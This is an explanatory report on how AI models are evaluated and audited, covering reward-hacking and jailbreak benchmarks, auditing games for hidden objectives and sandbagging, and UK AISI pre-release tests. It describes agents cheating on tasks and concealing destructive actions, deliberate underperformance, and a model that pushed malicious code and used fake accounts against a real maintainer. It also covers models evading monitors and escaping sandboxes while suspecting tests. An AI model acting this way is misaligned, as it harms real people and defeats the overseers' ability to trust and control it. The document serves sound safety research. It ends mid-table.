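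One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done. An agent can also cheat by tampering with the program that scores its work.

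Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, repeating each variant five times. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
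| Four models with public weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps are less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models could easily change if Gray Swan repeated the test. The rates also differ a lot between models from the same company, so a developer's reputation is a poor guide to any one of its models.

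Readers could not have built this table from the companies' differing system cards. Gray Swan gave every model the same scenarios, and it did not need the weights because it only had to set the agents a task and observe what they did. Gray Swan cannot tell from these results why the rates differ. Some models may have learned not to cheat, while others may have recognized the test and behaved better than usual. Gray Swan would need other evidence to distinguish these explanations, such as the models' full reasoning or records of how they behave in ordinary use.

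Another of Gray Swan's benchmarks measures how well safeguards resist attempts to get help with chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts, and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7%. An attacker can try many times, however. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher if the attacker learns from each failure, or lower if they keep repeating an idea that doesn't work. Faisal reports that Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

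The company also pays members of the public to attack models. In a competition from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and got past the safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8% of attempts. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. No single research group could try so many approaches, and the competition gives Gray Swan new attacks for later tests.

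Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this field. According to Faisal, it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It is also working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Nvidia's model still came last in the November competition and did badly on a separate test of hidden malicious instructions, which is some evidence that Gray Swan has not favoured Nvidia. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so others can check its calculations but not the private test questions.

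### Inability or a hidden safeguard?

Tests like these depend on the model giving its best effort, or at least on the tester being able to see when a safeguard has stepped in. Claude Fable 5 did not meet this condition when Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. Its safeguards for hacking and biology notified users when they passed a suspicious request to Claude Opus 4.8, but its limit on help with developing language models was hidden.

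Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to the passage in the 319-page system card where Anthropic explained its concern that recent models could speed up the development of their successors. The company argued that technical safeguards would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms," which ban using Claude to build competitors.

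Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That is negligible for most customers, but an outside evaluator testing whether a model can automate AI research may send almost only the kinds of requests that the restriction covered. If the model completes 50 of the evaluator's 100 tasks, it may be capable of only 50, or it may be capable of 80 and have failed 30 because of the restriction. An evaluator who could not tell which was true might underestimate the ability that had worried Anthropic enough to add the restriction.

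Many researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) collected several of the complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, was appalled that Anthropic could secretly reduce his access to a leading model, and called the company "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried.

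Howard's criticism would apply even to an announced restriction, whereas the problem for evaluators was the secrecy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* made a similar distinction, describing the visible filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights and treating the restriction on language model development as the damaging part.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Willison (2026) reproduced the company's explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust enough takes time. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests, which had allowed the company to release the model sooner with few false alarms. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It would now visibly route flagged requests to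 Opus 4.8 and give developers using the API a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

The new arrangement lets evaluators count the blocked requests. If the safeguards block 20 of 100 tasks and Fable 5 completes 60 of the remaining 80, a tester can report that the model solved 75% of the tasks it was allowed to attempt and would complete 60% of all the tasks for a customer. Neither figure fully measures the model's ability, because the blocked tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, but readers can see how many tasks were blocked and how many the model failed. The arrangement was also likely to increase false alarms, which Anthropic told Goldman to expect while it refined the safeguards.

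A visible safeguard can still change after the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that scores measured without the safeguards describe a model the public cannot use, while scores measured with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% that August to reduce false alarms, while continuing to bar work with possible military or criminal uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. Someone who tested Fable 5 on biology in July and again in late August could have found a big improvement even if the model had not changed. Evaluators therefore need to publish the test date and the share of blocked requests along with the score.

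### Differences between an API and the product

Similar confusion can arise when testers use an API to judge a product that most people reach through a website or an app. The company behind a chatbot may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or reference documents to the model, and some of these may be missing when a researcher connects through the API. Other businesses that build on the same model add their own components. A test through the API can therefore find faults that ordinary users never encounter, or miss faults that the extra components cause.

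Suppose a researcher uses an API to ask a chatbot about voting rules before an election, and a fifth of the answers are wrong. The company might object that some of the product's safeguards were inactive on the API. This could be fair, because election information changes quickly and a chatbot that can look up current rules may do much better than one relying on its training.

Researchers can settle such a dispute by putting the same questions to the web version and the API on the same day and publishing the two error rates separately. If the rates are similar, the missing safeguards cannot explain much of the problem. A study of what voters are told should give more weight to the web version, even though the API makes it much easier to ask thousands of questions.

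## Experiments on what auditors find with different access

Using only queries, Gray Swan found large differences between models, but Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. When they wrote in 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading private models had, as far as the public knew, relied mainly on black-box access, and they worried that regulators would come to accept this as normal. Companies had encouraged this. While lobbying the European Union over its AI law in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways than source code access to verify a system's performance, such as checking its inputs and outputs.

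### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues claim there are five limits. The first is that auditors can try only a few of the possible inputs, and their choices tend to miss jailbreaks (inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviors that only a particular trigger sets off).

The auditor also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot declines to answer, the model may have refused, or it may have written a harmful answer that a filter then blocked. The difference matters if someone might later obtain the model without the filter.

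Test results can also mislead, because they depend on the questions the auditor chose. A hiring system might pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the questions in advance can correct those answers and leave the flaw in place.

Having only query access also makes it harder for auditors to explain a model's decisions and help fix its problems. Some laws entitle people to an explanation when an automated decision harms them. An auditor who can only query the model can change one detail of a loan application to see whether the decision changes, but this often identifies the wrong cause. Asking a language model for its reasons is no more reliable, since the reasons it gives tend not to match how it reached the answer. If the auditor gives the developer a list of bad answers, the developer can train the model to avoid them,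 but this may not fix the underlying problem.

White-box access mostly gives auditors stronger ways to search for failures. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to attack a model with public weights, then trying the same inputs on the private models. An auditor with access to a private model's gradients would not need to rely on attacks carrying over from another model. The auditor could also alter the model's activations directly, without looking for an input that produces them. This could expose a backdoor whose trigger nobody would guess, though it may also produce failures that no real input would cause.

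Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide what to test. An auditor who learns that a company trained its model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people knows to look for that group's biases. Searches of widely used public datasets have found hateful material and child abuse content that earlier users had overlooked. A developer may also have spent months finding settings that make retraining work, and an auditor without them would have to find them independently. Internal records can show how the developer responded to problems it knew about.

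To limit leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. They also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. They argue that a company's own staff may be a bigger leak risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire staff away. The comparisons with financial auditing and nuclear inspection make deep access look feasible, but both professions rely on legal powers that AI auditors did not have. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that companies have strong incentives to limit access unless a law requires it.

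### O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits of algorithms, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) on her blog, mathbabe. She dismissed all five points, although she accepted that some were true as descriptions. In her view, an audit should establish whether a system is harming people, and engineers should find out why. She thinks these jobs should stay separate because an auditor who is also paid to fix problems has a reason to find fixable ones.

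On this view, an auditor doesn't need to be able to examine a system's parts or say how to repair it. Whether that is right depends on what the audit is for. A regulator deciding whether a lender has discriminated needs evidence of how it treated applicants. A company that has patched a dangerous model needs to know whether the patch fixed the underlying cause, and it can't learn that from evidence of past harm.

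If the law entitles a rejected applicant to an explanation, someone has to check whether the explanation is true. O'Neil calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and would rather measure harm, which is reasonable if harm is the question.

She also isn't worried by biased reasoning in a system that consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests. When a reader objected, she replied that every system needs constant monitoring anyway, because things change in unexpected ways. Monitoring works well for harm that builds up over many decisions, such as unfair loan refusals, because the auditor can catch it and the lender can compensate people. It works much less well when a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

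The dispute about coverage, by contrast, is about what data the auditor has. O'Neil uses all the historical data she can get, rather than invented inputs, to see how a system treated actual people. Few methods would be better for auditing a lender that has records of every application. But the company supplies the records, sometimes because a regulator requires it to, so she also has some outside-the-box access as Casper and colleagues define it. Harrington and Vermeulen found that AI developers shared no comparable usage information with researchers.

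A new model has no usage history, but its developer can test it on earlier traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes forecasts of how often OpenAI models would misbehave after release, based on a uniform sample of real traffic. Where the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was more accurate than one based on deliberately difficult prompts in all four categories that allowed the comparison, and more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of 11. Where rates changed less, it lost more comparisons than it won. These results support O'Neil's preference for real data over invented questions. Because the developer holds the traffic, they also show why an auditor would want more access than the ability to query the model.

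### How much 10,000 clean answers prove

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 independent queries from the same range of conversations that customers will have, and the model fails in none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/10,000.

If n queries produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures in use as the failure rate multiplied by the number of queries. After 10,000 queries without a failure, the upper bound therefore allows about 300,000 failures in a billion similar conversations. The model may be far safer than that, but 10,000 queries are too few to establish it.

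The upper bound on the failure rate falls only in proportion to the number of queries, so an auditor would need about three billion queries without a failure to bring it down to one expected failure in a billion conversations. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper bound of 0.00053% for models that made no mistakes in a million attempts at variations of a school math problem. This is higher than 3/n because it uses a stricter confidence level, and it would still allow 5,300 failures in a billion. Outside testers may not get near a million attempts, since, as Charnock and colleagues point out, limits on the rate of queries can prevent statistically significant results.

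Testers can learn more from each query by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given bad behavior, then used the highest probabilities to forecast the risk across far more queries than they had tested. Grey-box access makes this easier if it includes token probabilities.

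All these methods assume that the test queries resemble real ones. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions only when a message contains a certain nine-digit code, and the auditor's queries never include it. The model would pass all 10,000 queries with or without this backdoor, so the clean result is no evidence about the backdoor. If the code later spreads online and appears in one of every 1,000 conversations, a billion conversations would contain a million failures, more than three times the apparent maximum. Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem.

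Less contrived differences also matter. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that deliberate or accidental shifts in what users send can make rare failures much more common. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), researchers used a smaller test set to forecast the highest risk that toxic prompts from real users would produce. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

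### A search for a hidden objective

To test whether deeper access helps auditors, researchers need a model whose fault they know. They usually train the fault into the model themselves and call the result a model organism. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), a study led by Anthropic.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers taught their model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed error was rating recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. It also exploited errors it had read about but had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits. Further training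 made it conceal the objective when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team had the weaker access, and its failure may have been partly due to its members or its choice of methods. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, while the successful teams used both, so it is unclear which mattered more. One of the successful teams' tools was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, such as a feature for flattery.

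Anthropic researchers later had AI agents play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. The search may have been unusually useful because the training data included documents that openly described the errors. A company whose model picked up a bad objective by accident would probably have no such documents.

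### AuditBench

A game with human teams is expensive, and people can't replay it once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for AI agents to audit in *AuditBench*. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

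Each behavior appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair then received weaker training against confessing, and the other received stronger training. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses matched the behavior.

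With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then added three black-box tools that an ordinary chat window does not offer:

- prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer
- user persona sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message
- text completion, in which the model continues plain text with no chat format.

On their own, these tools made almost no difference, partly because the agent used them badly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where text completion was available. When a helper model generated many varied prompts for each tool, the success rate rose to 58.0% with text completion, 53.2% with user persona sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

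White-box tools did not beat these results. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse than chat alone. One tool, which steers the model toward honesty by changing its activations, cut overall success to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

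White-box tools helped more in some individual cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It noticed in 15 runs when it used prefilling with the helper model. No white-box tool helped the agent find the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers, but user persona sampling did, because the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic.

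AuditBench is good evidence that a skilled black-box auditor can beat a clumsy white-box one. It is weaker evidence about Casper and colleagues' wider claim, because the white-box tools could only read or steer activations. The agent could not retrain the models, attack them with gradients or search their training data. Text completion also had an advantage with models trained on documents, because it prompts them to produce more text like those documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

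The ranking also lasted only two months. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) then described an add-on trained to make models report behaviors they have learned. The add-on outperformed every black-box and white-box tool on AuditBench, and with it 50 of the 56 models gave a correct report at least occasionally. Attaching such an add-on requires more access than an ordinary API gives.

### When a model's explanations are false

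The black-box tools in AuditBench work by getting a model to produce outputs that reveal its hidden behavior. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model's explanation of its decisions is missing or wrong. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and the rest to give only the decision.

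An AI auditor saw ten decisions from each model and had to predict others. The table shows how often it was right, including when it used relevance patching, the best of the white-box tools. Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact affected the decision.

| What the auditor saw | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
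| Ten decisions and the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

The model's stated reasons were the best guide when they were true and slightly worse than no explanation when they were false. Relevance patching helped about equally in both cases, because it did not depend on the model's honesty. This supports Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box explanations are unreliable, but the gain from patching was modest, at four or five points. Most other white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, were no better than the ten decisions alone. They tended to show which facts the model had read rather than which it had used.

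### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A model that hides an ability is especially hard for a black-box tester to detect, because a deliberate wrong answer can look just like a real mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this behavior, called sandbagging, with outside partners. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. Another team had to identify those two without wrongly flagging the other three.

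The auditing team had 160 person-hours in the first phase and could read transcripts, question the models and apply probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and classified two correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would get two or three right on average.

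Black-box methods had very little success. The probes did better and would have somewhat improved the first-phase answers, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on them much. Retraining was the most effective method. An underperforming model recovered its full ability every time the researchers trained it on a single correct answer from the test in question. Some of this evidence comes from after the game, because the team ran out of time to try retraining on every test.

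Retraining also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a model is deceptive. It matters less to one who only wants to know how dangerous the model could be, because they can use the score after retraining either way.

The summary in AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that retraining may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to write a perfect answer for the model to learn from, and that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. The institute seeks such access for its own work, so it has an interest in making this point, but its experiment supports it. The experiment involved only five models and one auditing team, so it doesn't show how often any method would succeed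 elsewhere.

### Planted and natural faults

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the faults themselves, so they knew the right answer. But a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting matters. They used several methods to train each of three harmless habits into small models, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

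How often white-box tools found the habit still depended heavily on how the model had learned it. Activation oracles identified it 41.1% of the time on average in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. When the researchers mixed the habit into part of a model's original training, which is probably closer to how a natural fault would arise, the oracles identified it 10.8% of the time. This suggests that white-box tools would do worse on a real model than many experiments with planted faults indicate.

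The tools also generally did best when they could compare the altered model with the original. Outside auditors would often have no original to compare against, which is another reason to give them access to related models, as Bucknall and Trager recommended.

Planting a fault can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's and that they scored 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. Retraining the same rules with a gentler method repaired much of this damage. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain Pando's poor results for that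 tool, although Wang and colleagues found only a correlation.

They also built models with biases that a medical chatbot might pick up, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor could question each model, read its reasoning and use one of three white-box tools. All three tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering toward honesty made it worse at finding an age bias. Black-box audits succeeded most often on models that mentioned the bias in their reasoning. This is a more natural version of Pando's result, because the researchers had not trained the models to mention the bias in their reasoning or to leave it out.

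Planted faults may sometimes be harder to find than faults that arise on their own. The underperforming models in the AISI study had learned to do badly without reasoning about it in their chain of thought. A model that decided for itself to hide an ability would probably have to reason about when to do so, and an auditor who could read its chain of thought might catch it.

In AuditBench there was also always something to find, which isn't true of real audits. The agent could make ten guesses with no penalty for the nine or more that were wrong. An auditor who gave a company ten suspicions about a sound model would waste much of the company's time, and after a few such reports the company might stop investigating them.

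## The UK AI Security Institute's tests before release

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the sandbagging game, also tests companies' real models, often before release. The British government founded it in November 2023, and it is now a directorate of the science department. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and reports research on more than 30 leading systems over two years.

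The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Leading developers grant access voluntarily, as Stan explains in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would like to work out good practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards. One advantage of voluntary access is that companies have supplied versions of their models that a law might not have listed. But it also means that any government can block the tests if it persuades the company to withhold its model.

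### How a test runs

The company gives the institute a pre-release version of the model, often with some or all safeguards switched off. The institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 this way.

The institute then gives the model tasks to complete. The main subjects include hacking, chemistry and biology. Since May 2026 the institute has also measured how easily a monitor could catch a model misbehaving. For some of this work its researchers read the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

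No law guarantees the institute a minimum testing time, so it has to fit its work in before the company's chosen release date. Other outside testers have had only a week or two with some models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers complained that they were getting far less time with models before release. These testers may not have worked for the institute, but it faces the same release schedules.

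The public sees only part of the results. The institute publishes blog posts and technical reports, and companies sometimes summarize its findings in their system cards. The institute does not always name the model it tested. One of the newest models in its December 2026 results appears only under the code name DERWENT, with no indication of who made it. Such secrecy may be necessary for testing an unreleased product, but it prevents customers from connecting a worrying result with a model they may already be using.

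### The first joint tests, and a cyber test from 2026

The first tests with published results covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and OpenAI's o1. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, ran them with its new American counterpart. The two institutes compared each model with earlier ones on biology, hacking and software development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards and got past them in most cases. The two governments published the reports in November and December 2024, after the models had come out, so customers, unlike the companies, could not act on the results before release. In the reports, the institutes cautioned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

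By 2026 the tasks were much harder. The institute runs its cyber tests on ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI agent has to break into and move through. In May of that year it published results for a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the checkpoint completed a range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

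Ten attempts are enough to show that the model can do the task but not how reliably. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. But staff on a real network might notice the first attempt and respond, so results from a simulated network could overstate the danger.

The new checkpoint came only a month after the model's launch and outperformed the earlier versions. Test results from the launch version would soon have understated what "Mythos Preview" could do.

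### The incident during cyber testing

On July 28, 2026, the institute's security team noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The system was running a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had given the agents real internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

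Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarizes the institute's review of 122 runs of the exercise with several models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs. That is about one run in five, compared with one in 79 for all the other models together.

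In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute also acknowledged that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour".

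The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on October 1, 2026, that it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed their design. It could then resume most of its work. These changes were clearly necessary, but an agent with little or no internet access is not in a real attacker's position and may more easily detect that it is being tested.

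Readers of Anthropic's own card would not have expected anything so serious. In its tests, Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and better than most earlier Claude models. The company did warn that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and seemed to know that they were wrong. The institute's results show how far this behavior could go when a model had real targets and no filters. They do not contradict the card, because the institute's setup was unusually permissive. The incident was one of several in 2026, some of them in companies' own evaluations. In September, Anthropic said it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment because of recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests.

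### Did the model think the people were real?

The institute and Anthropic each investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way and published their conclusions on October 23. In the institute's investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, as it had in the original incident, but its justifications were invalid.

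In the second half of the study, Mythos 5 frequently went ahead with attacks in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said such an attack would harm real people. This makes it hard to defend the model on the grounds that hacking was its task and nobody can be harmed in a simulation. Its belief that the targets were simulated looks at least partly like an excuse. Even if the belief was sincere, it was wrong in the original case, where the maintainer was a real person.

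Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right to me only if testers also check whether it was reasonable to conclude that the situation was simulated, because a model that attacks obviously fictional targets in a hacking exercise has done what it was told.

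XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have improved through training, or they may have become better at recognizing an evaluation. Only improvement through training would make them safer in ordinary use.

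Both explanations could be partly true, and repeating the same exercise would not distinguish between them. The institute published its first report on the incident in August, so the training data of a later model could include accounts of it, and the model could have recognized the scenario. Researchers could make the exercise gradually more realistic and see whether the good behavior lasts, or look for similar attacks in records of ordinary use. With white-box access, they could also try to suppress the model's awareness of the test by changing its activations.

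### Models that suspect a test

The institute returned to the problem on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions, its written reasoning or both. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude from pre-release tests that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

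凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the publication, gives the main figures. One test measured the hardest math problems a model can solve without writing out its steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot check steps the model never writes down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

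In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with 32% for DERWENT and under 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

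The institute also found that in 96% of runs of one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Anthropic's figure of 43% for the same model comes closer than the 96% to measuring whether the thought of being in a test changed what the model did. As cheema explains, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored how strongly the model's internal signals tied its awareness of the test to a concrete choice. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored at least 6 out of 10. The 96% does not show that the model was sure it was in a test, or that the thought affected its behavior. The two percentages come from different tests, so both can be right.

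In the worst case, a behavioral test can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers will see misbehavior in only 0.4% of them, which is 25 times lower than the true rate. Adding more runs would not correct this error.

It would help to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary use. A model that does so just as often with customers as in testing may behave much the same in both settings. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from ordinary use and behaves differently in each.

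This problem affects some results more than others. A model that completes a cyber range has the skill to do it, whatever it believed at the time, but a failure could be deliberate. Bad behavior in a test is still a warning, but good behavior is now less reassuring. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, while one that suspects it is in a hacking exercise may behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it thought they were simulated.

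The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves.

### Who tests first

The institute could examine Mythos 5.2 before release only because a dispute over its access to Anthropic's models had ended a few weeks earlier. In June 2026 the US restricted foreigners' access to the company's most advanced models. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, reported that White House officials saw "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain. The US later restored access.

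Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to a set of American organizations and promised to work with the US government on wider access. The British Cabinet Office replied only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that people in Britain began to fear that only the US government would review the leading models.

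The reason became clearer on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

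It is less certain which other models the institute missed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three models released on September 22, but neither company confirmed this.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Did the institute test it before release? |
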